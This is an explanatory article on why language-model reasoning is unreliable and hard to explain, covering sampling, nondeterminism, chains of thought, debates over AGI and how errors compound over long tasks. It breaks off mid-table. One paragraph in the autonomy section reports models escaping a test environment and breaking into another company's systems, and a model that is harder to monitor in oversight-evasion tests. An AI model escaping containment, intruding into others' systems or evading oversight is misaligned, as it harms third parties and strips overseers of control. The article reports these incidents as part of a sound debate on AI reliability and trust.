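# Reliability and explainability of higher-order reasoning in large language models as barriers to general intelligence

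## What reliable and explainable reasoning means in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by estimating what comes next. Developers fit its billions of numerical parameters to a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, which is a problem of reliability. It may also explain an answer with reasons that played no part in producing it, which is a problem of explainability. Many researchers hold that general intelligence requires reasoning free of both problems.

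Despite both problems, language models can do difficult tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026, and that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models also finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But they still get some elementary questions wrong, and frequent success isn't enough for anyone who has to depend on the result.

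### One token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software first splits the input text into tokens, and the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, and the program appends it to the text. The computation then repeats on the longer text. Each run through the network is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes thousands of them.

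If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service program with four candidate next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
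| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A greedy decoder always picks the most likely token. A sampling decoder picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 this program would deny the request in about one run in fifty on the same input. Operators accept this randomness partly because greedily decoded text tends to become repetitive.

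One unlikely sampled token can matter a great deal, because it becomes part of the input for every later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations, and an early difference can lead two runs to produce very different text. If the model is an agent, meaning that other software lets it call tools and act on the results, the two runs may also end in different actions.

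### Why identical requests can still give different text

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder is greedy and the output should be the same every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

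The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a timing test on a smaller model.

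Rounding changes the text only where two tokens nearly tie, but near-ties are common in long answers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The paper tests four small models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For the most sensitive model, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, and not at all in a 32-bit one. The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On the other tests, the same model's accuracy varied by a point or two.

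Engineers can remove this variation if they accept the trade-offs. This makes the model repeatable but not necessarily reliable, because a model that gives a wrong answer under fixed conditions will then give it every time.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

Take a small problem:

> A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. Clocks at the destination run one hour ahead. The museum there is a 20-minute walk from the station. It closes at 13:00 and admits nobody during the last 45 minutes. Can a passenger on this train get in today?

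Five linked inferences settle it:

1. The train arrives at 11:05 by the clock at the point of departure.
2. That is 12:05 local time.
3. The passenger reaches the door at 12:25.
4. The last admission is at 12:15.
5. 12:25 is later than 12:15, so the answer is no.

A model can output "No" straight away, or it can write out the five lines first. Such text, which a model writes before its final answer, is called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how much a chain of thought can help. They put eight worked examples into the prompt of a large Google model, which then reached the best score at the time on a standard set of mathematical word problems.

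The usual explanation for the gain is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform. Once the model has written "12:05", the next pass can start from it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls multi-step inference implicit reasoning when it is unwritten and explicit reasoning when it is written out. The survey reports that the large gains from explicit reasoning are in mathematics and symbolic logic. The benefit is often negligible on questions that mostly test knowledge, and accuracy falls on some intuitive judgements.

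Wei and colleagues used examples to get models to write out their reasoning steps. Developers now train models to write these steps unprompted, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Models trained this way are called reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one training method in detail. In the first version, R1-Zero, the model writes 16 attempts at each training question. An automatic check gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. Attempts earn a separate reward for keeping the reasoning between the prescribed markers.

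The training algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the steps, so a chain of thought that reached "No" on the museum problem through faulty steps would get the same +1.73 as a sound one.

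DeepSeek chose this deliberately because it expected human patterns of reasoning to hold the model back and found that neural networks used as graders could be exploited during long training. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 competition that Yuan and colleagues also used rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but performance slightly worse. This small drop suggests that the text that best helps a model reach an answer need not be the text that best informs a reader.

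### What "higher-order reasoning" refers to

"Higher-order reasoning" has no standard definition. In education, the term goes back to Benjamin Bloom's 1956 taxonomy of learning objectives, which ranks comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation above the recall of facts. Yet even in that field, Lombardi (2023), in *On the Horizon*, finds that researchers characterise higher-order thinking in disparate ways. Computer scientists use the term even more loosely. *High Order Reasoning for Time Critical Recommendation in Evidence-based Medicine* (2024) applies it to reasoning, decision-making and problem-solving in general, while *HI-TOM* (2023) uses "higher-order" for nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob believes about Carol's opinion.

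Higher-order reasoning here means reasoning that combines many inferences into one argument and keeps track of how that argument is going. The museum problem is a small example. Each inference is trivial, but it is harder to carry results forward, remember which town's clock a figure belongs to, and recognise when the question is settled. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what has turned up so far. The paper distinguishes reasoning from memorisation and from comprehension, its term for learned association. For example, a question that requires only the name of a well-known fallacy can be answered from memory, without any search.

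Higher-order logic is a different subject from higher-order reasoning. First-order logic makes general statements about objects, such as "all cats are mammals". Second-order logic adds general statements about the properties of objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2007) explains. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a claim that all cats share some property which is enough to make any animal a mammal. The order of a logic depends on what its statements can range over, not on the length of an argument, so a thousand-step calculation may use only first-order logic.

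### Capability, accuracy and reliability

Suppose two models repeatedly take a test of 100 problems. Model A always solves the same 50 and never solves the rest, while Model B solves each problem on half of its attempts. Both models have an accuracy, or average share of correct answers, of 50%. B is more capable, in the sense of what a model can solve at all, because with enough attempts it will solve all 100 problems. But A is better to build on because a user can learn which problems to give it.

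*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) captures the difference with a formula that takes the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0. A model that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without accuracy beside it. The narrower kind of reliability that matters for long arguments is consistently *correct* output across repeated attempts, rewordings and longer tasks.

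Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four components, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A robust system performs steadily when conditions change, for instance when "closes at 13:00" becomes "shuts at one". Predictability is whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate, and safety concerns how bad its failures are. For systems that act in the world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can govern them. It recommends measuring the whole course of a task as well as its outcome.

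### When the answer and the explanation come apart

A self-explanation is a model's account to a user of why it answered as it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) includes chains of thought in this category. But they are worth distinguishing from explanations written after the answer, because a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds, which depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a flawed medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes this definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Correctness depends only on whether the argument's steps are true and lead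 to the conclusion. The museum problem shows how an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others.

| What produced the answer | What the explanation states | Answer | Steps correct? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five inferences | The five inferences | No (right) | Yes | Yes |
| A learned association: puzzles that mention a last admission usually end in "too late" | The five inferences | No (right) | Yes | No |
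| A calculation that took 85 minutes as 1 hour 45, giving 12:45 at the door | That same calculation | No (right) | No | Yes |
| A calculation that left out the clock change, giving 11:25 at the door | That same calculation | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

In the learned-association example, the explanation is a good argument but misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and checking the steps wouldn't reveal this. The example is invented, but the mechanism is real. Pan and colleagues report that performance on multi-step factual questions fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such direct associations. In the example with the missing clock change, the answer is wrong but the explanation accurately shows where it came from. This explanation is arguably more useful because a reader can find the mistake and correct it, though a reader who also overlooks the clock change may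 find it quite plausible.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to measure because there is no independent record of a model's "real" reasons to compare an explanation with. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even a faithful explanation can be too technical for the person who has to act on it, so they want explanations to be usable as well as faithful.

At least in mathematics, correctness no longer has to rest on a reader's judgement. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. This establishes that the theorem holds as formally stated, but it does not make the proof intelligible.

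How much reliability and explainability matter for general intelligence depends on the definition. Some researchers define it as human-level performance across most intellectual tasks, some as the ability to do most economically valuable work, and others as efficiency in learning unfamiliar skills. A system whose answers were reliable but unexplained might well meet the economic definition but not one that required understanding.

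## The arguments that general intelligence requires reliable and explainable reasoning

Researchers who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires reliable and explainable reasoning may be making any of three claims:

- A system with arbitrary gaps in its abilities isn't general. This is a claim about definition, and its best-known advocate is Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind.
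- A model that fails erratically is matching patterns without understanding. This is a claim about evidence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has defended versions of it since 1998.
- Nobody should give a system autonomy unless its errors are rare and people can check its reasons. This is a practical claim. Marcus holds it, and so, in some form, do companies whose models he criticises.

The claims are independent. A model might understand mathematics but have gaps elsewhere, and a system that everyone agreed to call general might still be too unreliable to run a power grid.

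### Jagged intelligence and the meaning of "general"

In 2025, after OpenAI had described GPT-5 as PhD-level, Hassabis said that chatbots still make simple mistakes in high-school maths and counting when a question is posed in a certain way. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that this "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Future of Intelligence*, he spoke of "jagged intelligences", which reach PhD level at some things and fall below high-school level at others. Asianet Newsable reports that two months later, in New Delhi, he said current systems are very poor at some things, "including sometimes the same things" they are good at. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, he listed consistency among the abilities that AGI will require, along with continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory.

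Hassabis starts from the word "general" and defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He was a student when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and he found Kasparov more impressive. Kasparov could compete with the machine on equal terms and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car, Hassabis said in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces.

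"Jagged" can describe two different faults. Model A from the earlier comparison always solves the same half of the problems, so it has gaps in its range. Deep Blue was an extreme case of this. Model B can solve any of the problems, but only about half the time, so it is unreliable throughout. The meaning of "general" is enough to rule out A as a general intelligence, but ruling out B also requires the premise that having an ability means being able to use it whenever it is needed. This premise seems reasonable, since we wouldn't say a pianist had learned a sonata if she got through it on only half her attempts.

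The argument also depends on the gaps being arbitrary. If someone can't speak Finnish because she has never studied it, nobody counts that against her general intelligence. A gap looks arbitrary when a system succeeds at a hard task but fails at an easier one of the same kind, as when a model with a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad gets an elementary sum wrong. People sometimes have such lapses too, as Vladimir Kramnik did in 2006 when, as world chess champion, he overlooked a mate in one move against a computer. So the requirement has to be a matter of degree, and Hassabis doesn't say in these interviews how rare the lapses must be.

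Hassabis thinks these inconsistencies have several causes. Models receive text as tokens, so they may not have access to the individual letters that a user asks them to count. Reasoning models don't consistently use their extra thinking time to double-check their answers; he guessed in December 2025 that developers were about halfway to fixing this. A model also computes a probability for each next token but has no comparable measure of confidence in a whole statement, so it sometimes answers when it should decline. Hassabis thinks developers can fix such causes one by one and then see what remains. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he forecast AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, but in 2028 or 2029 by October 2026. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports that he still expects AGI to differ from current models in thinking consistently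 and proposing original ideas. Hassabis therefore sees inconsistency as a barrier that engineers will probably remove within a few years.

The main objection is that generality may be a matter of results. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) recalls OpenAI's long-standing goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this goal and still have gaps, since the goal covers only "most" such work. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the model's launch in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies. In April 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick had already proposed the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change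 how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to know where they can help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Some definitions of general intelligence suit a purpose better than others, though measurement can't settle which is right. An economist who wants to predict effects on employment has good reason to prefer OpenAI's. Hassabis's is more useful for predicting how a system will handle an unfamiliar task, because if its gaps are arbitrary, success on past tasks is weak evidence about the next one. Reliability matters even under OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous". A system that needs an expert to notice its mistakes isn't highly autonomous, so Mollick's jagged AGI might not qualify.

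### Erratic failures as evidence about understanding

Doug Lenat spent decades building Cyc, a reasoning system based on hand-written common-sense knowledge. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe asking ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet*. It told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Anyone who understood the first statement would know that he does. They argue that the first statement must therefore have come from something other than understanding, such as how often the words "Romeo" and "suicide" occur together. Lenat and Marcus conclude that language models understand too little about how the world works and produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct.

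In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus argues that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples but tend to break down outside it, a weakness he first described in 1998. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Davos that language models can't connect cause and effect well enough to predict the consequences of their actions, Kahn reports. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) holds that language models only simulate reasoning. It cites a 2025 survey, conducted before the results of 2026, in which 76% of AI professionals thought current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

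A mistake alone is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand. People who understand addition still make slips in long sums, and some of a model's mistakes have little to do with understanding, such as those caused by an unlucky sample during decoding or by tokens that hide the letters in a word. The argument is strongest when the task is short and the model has just stated everything it needs, as in the Romeo example, which required only one trivial inference.

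This argument's greatest difficulty is that models have made discoveries. In April 2026 Hassabis said that he had yet to see a "massive discovery" by an AI system, and that going beyond what is known can't be pattern matching, because there is no pattern to match. A month later the general-purpose OpenAI model mentioned earlier solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra then helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. A sceptic could reply that these systems combined known methods in a new way, which may be true, but much of human mathematics does the same. Hassabis proposes harder tests, such as inventing problems that mathematicians would consider worth a lifetime's work, or deriving Einstein's 1905 results from what scientists knew in 1901. But these test originality, and a system could fail both and still understand a great deal.

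The discoveries are stronger evidence against another of Marcus's inferences. He argued that nobody is going to "solve physics" with systems that can't play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, had reported that reasoning models failed at larger versions of the puzzle. The inference assumes that a system that fails at something easy will also fail at something hard. This generally holds for people, but the jaggedness that Hassabis describes is evidence that it doesn't hold for language models, because the tasks that are hard for them aren't always the ones that are hard for people.

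Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, falls between the two sides. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain themselves. If she is right, an odd failure shows that a model reached its answer differently from a person, but doesn't settle whether it understood.

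### Marcus's reply about human error

Marcus grants that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which takes at least 255 moves, but he argues that AGI shouldn't copy human weaknesses. He says it should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability", and he has no interest in an AGI that fails to carry the one in a sum because people sometimes do. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a program with gigabytes of it.

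Most of this doesn't defend the claim about understanding. If people who understand the puzzle fail with eight discs, failing with eight discs doesn't show a lack of understanding, whatever kind of AGI anyone wants. The remark about memory does address the problem, because it gives a reason to excuse people but not models. But a system can have a lot of storage without being able to use it. Hassabis compares a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, to human working memory. He points out that even with a window of millions of tokens, a model still has to find the ones that matter for the decision at hand.

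Taken as a definition of general intelligence, the reply sets a standard that no person meets. This standard is also stricter than the one for deduction in Lenat and Marcus's own paper, under which a system needs to reason only as deeply as people generally do. Anyone who defines AGI as human-level ability can reject that definition.

The reply works much better as a practical aim. People make mistakes in arithmetic, which is why they use calculators, and nobody would buy a calculator that made as many. This aim also suggests how to build what Marcus wants. A language model that writes a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, then runs it, combines adaptability with a computer's reliability. Marcus accepts that models can sometimes do this but says they don't do it reliably. That criticism is fair, but it applies to the model and its tools together, so it can't be checked by testing the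 model alone.

### Autonomy and the sixteen requirements

The practical claim, that companies should not give systems autonomy before fully understanding them, has support inside the companies. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters that the more models do on their own, the more people need to be able to trust them. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Yet Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, called the decline serious, and released the model anyway. Companies evidently can give systems autonomy without fully understanding them.

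Lenat and Marcus spell out what trust would require. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have:

| Requirement | What the system should do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Explanation | Recount the reasoning behind any answer |
| 2. Deduction | Draw logical conclusions, do arithmetic and spot contradictions |
| 3. Induction | Generalise from examples and judge whether past facts still hold |
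| 4. Analogy | Relate things that seem unconnected |
| 5. Abduction | Infer the best explanation of what it observes |
| 6. Theory of mind | Model what a user knows and wants, and what it can do itself |
| 7. Quantifier fluency | Distinguish "every Swede has a king" (the same one) from "every Swede has a mother" |
| 8. Modal fluency | Reason about hopes, beliefs, plans and possibilities |
| 9. Defeasibility | Revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives |
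| 10. Pro and con arguments | Weigh reasons when a question has no single right answer |
| 11. Contexts | Recognise where, when and for whom a statement holds |
| 12. Meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning | Judge what it knows and how its current attempt is going |
| 13. Explicit ethics | Follow principles that the people it affects can inspect |
| 14. Sufficient speed | Respond quickly enough for the task |
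| 15. Sufficient language and embodiment | Converse, perceive and move as far as the task demands |
| 16. Broad and deep knowledge | Use common sense and find the facts it needs |

The standard for explanation is that a user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more and more fundamental answers, until they end in first principles or given facts. Each fact or rule should have a known source. In the museum problem from earlier, a user might ask why the passenger can't get in. The system should answer that she reaches the door at 12:25 and that the last admission is at 12:15. If the user asks why it is 12:15, the system should answer that last admission is 45 minutes before the museum closes at 13:00. If the user then asks why it closes at 13:00, no calculation can justify the answer, so the system should cite the museum's published opening hours and ideally say when they were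 last updated. If the hours are out of date, the user can then find the mistake, even though every step of the reasoning was valid.

This standard requires explanations to have correct steps and sourced facts. They must also be faithful, because the user is asking for the reasoning that actually led to the answer. Lenat and Marcus also want them to be as concise as the user's knowledge and time require. A logic-based system can give a faithful explanation by showing its derivation. A language model can answer a string of "why?" questions fluently, but each reply is newly generated text. Tudor and colleagues warn that such an explanation may describe a different solution or be made up.

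Meta-reasoning is the requirement closest to the self-monitoring part of higher-order reasoning. Lenat and Marcus want a system to assess how good it is at various tasks and to offer a wild guess less readily than a well-supported conclusion. It should also be able to pause in the middle of a problem, check whether its approach is working, and change course. This would help with the problem Hassabis describes, in which models answer when they should decline.

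Tudor and colleagues adopt all 16 requirements and add two: detecting inconsistencies and reasoning from alternative assumptions. However, the original list comes from reflection on how people reason, and a critic can accept it as an account of what trust requires but deny that general intelligence requires every item.

Explanation is the most doubtful requirement, because people often can't meet it themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In another, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon"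 made them about twice as likely to give the related answer, in this case the detergent Tide. They tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour. Instead, they infer a reason that would make sense, much as an onlooker would, and they are right when the real cause happens to be obvious. Their explanations can therefore be plausible but unfaithful, like those of a model that gives a textbook argument for an answer it reached by association. Since people are the standard example of general intelligence, this seems a decisive reason not to make faithful self-explanation part of the definition.

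The comparison with people is less damaging to the practical claim. Lenat and Marcus accept that people don't usually hold each other to the standard they propose, but point out that it is normal in science and in important decisions about health or money. Society also relies on examinations, track records, second opinions and the threat of a lawsuit to keep surgeons reliable, rather than on their introspection. Some of these safeguards work less well for language models. A second surgeon may notice what the first one missed, but a second copy of a model is likely to have the same weaknesses as the first, and the same flaw can appear in millions of conversations.

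The practical claim needs a limit, because reasons matter less when people can check results directly. If Lean has verified a proof, a mathematician can trust the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof. Checkable reasons matter most for tasks like medical diagnosis or a long series of actions by an agent, where people may discover a mistake too late or not at all.

### Evidence for and against each claim

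Evidence can show whether Hassabis's definition is useful, though no experiment can establish what "general" means. The definition would gain support if jagged systems kept failing unpredictably on new kinds of work despite excellent scores on familiar ones, and lose support if a system with obvious gaps did most jobs without supervision. Google DeepMind has published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI, but 24matins notes that there is still no universal test.

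The pattern of errors matters more to the claim about understanding than the number of errors. A drop in accuracy when a researcher changed only names or wording would support the claim, as would failures at short, easy inferences from facts the model had just stated. Errors that mainly accumulate with the length of a task, and that a model corrects when it rechecks its work, would suggest ordinary slips. Evidence that a model uses the same internal procedure for many versions of a problem would count more directly against the claim.

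The practical claim depends on how systems perform in use. Serious accidents that began with a rare error, or with reasoning that nobody could check, would support it. So would experiments in which faithful explanations helped supervisors catch mistakes they would otherwise have missed. A long safe record for opaque systems would count against the claim if they did work in which bad results are hard to spot.

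## How errors accumulate over a long chain of steps

A language model can get almost every step of a long task right and still fail the task, because a single mistake may spoil the result. The simplest way to calculate how often this happens rests on two assumptions. The step accuracy, p, is the same at every step regardless of what came before, and the language model never repairs a mistake. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability

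P(success) = pⁿ

At a step accuracy of 99%, the five-step museum problem comes out right 95% of the time, but a problem with 100 steps only 37% of the time. To find the longest task that a model completes at some success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln p = ln s. The horizon length is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
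| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Half of all runs have failed by about step 69 when per-step accuracy is 99%, and by about step 693 when it is 99.9%. When accuracy is close to 100%, this 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so reducing the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long.

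Yann LeCun applied this arithmetic in 2023, treating each token as a step. He argued that if every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He thought fixing this would require a major redesign of language models.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue for optimism. For a model's 50% horizon to keep doubling from one step, its step accuracy must rise from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8% and then 97.9%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain than the last, so scores on short questions can seem to level off while the length of the tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

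Both conclusions follow from the formula. Any constant error rate above zero guarantees failure on a long enough task, as LeCun said, but "long enough" may be 70 steps or 7,000. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to keep halving the error rate, which the formula does not address. LeCun's version also overstates the risk from each token, because most sentences have many acceptable wordings and a model that has written something false can correct it a few lines later, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do.

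### A task with nothing to work out

To test the two assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task so that a model couldn't fail for lack of knowledge or a plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the prompt names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "crane" is 34, "table" is −12 and "mouse" is 57, the totals after three turns should be 34, 22 and 79. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

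The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no knowledge that the smaller ones lack.

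Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so the first assumption was false for these models. One possible reason is that models handle long inputs worse than short ones, whatever the inputs contain. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by editing the record of the model's previous answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free record, which is the effect of length, and it fell further as they inserted more errors.

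They call this second effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a program first trained to continue text, because the most likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Three models with over 200 billion parameters handled long tasks with almost no trouble when the record contained no errors, but inserting errors still made them less accurate. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, so the comparison with ordinary human slips doesn't account for this kind of failure.

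Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The chains of thought also didn't refer back to earlier answers, which left little way for old mistakes to cause new ones. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove the effect. Telling a model to check its own answers removed only part of it, but deleting earlier turns from the input did help.

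A last experiment put all the words into a single turn and searched for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models managed no more than about six words. With one, the differences between models were large:

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Errors implied by the pⁿ formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
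| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These are 2025 results, and newer models are considerably stronger. The results still partly counter LeCun's argument, because GPT-5 stayed accurate through a much longer chain of thought than his argument suggests it could. But adding up a list is an easy case, because the sum can be split into parts and the parts added in any order, so each step doesn't have to depend on the one before. A model working on a real project also has to decide what the steps are, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for that.

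In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) studied tasks whose steps depend on each other. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool to inspect each node and find out where to go next. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every run with four hops, 20% of runs with eight, and 7% with sixteen. At sixteen hops, all nine models in the study, most of them now old, succeeded in at most a third of runs. Across the four kinds of task, a pⁿ curve fit the decline better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

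The formula can fit well even if its assumptions don't hold. Within Mittal's long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal also found that shortening the history made performance decline faster, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that deleting it helped. The results probably differ because of what the history contained. In the running sum, a model needs only the latest total, so old turns mostly provide bad examples. In other tasks, the history includes work that the model still needs.

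### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Marcus called a possible knockout blow, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that become harder as pieces are added: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, and Blocks World. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in their reasoning.

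The pⁿ formula gives a less dramatic explanation of the Hanoi results. A puzzle with d discs takes at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of chances to make an error.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% step accuracy | Success at 99.9% step accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
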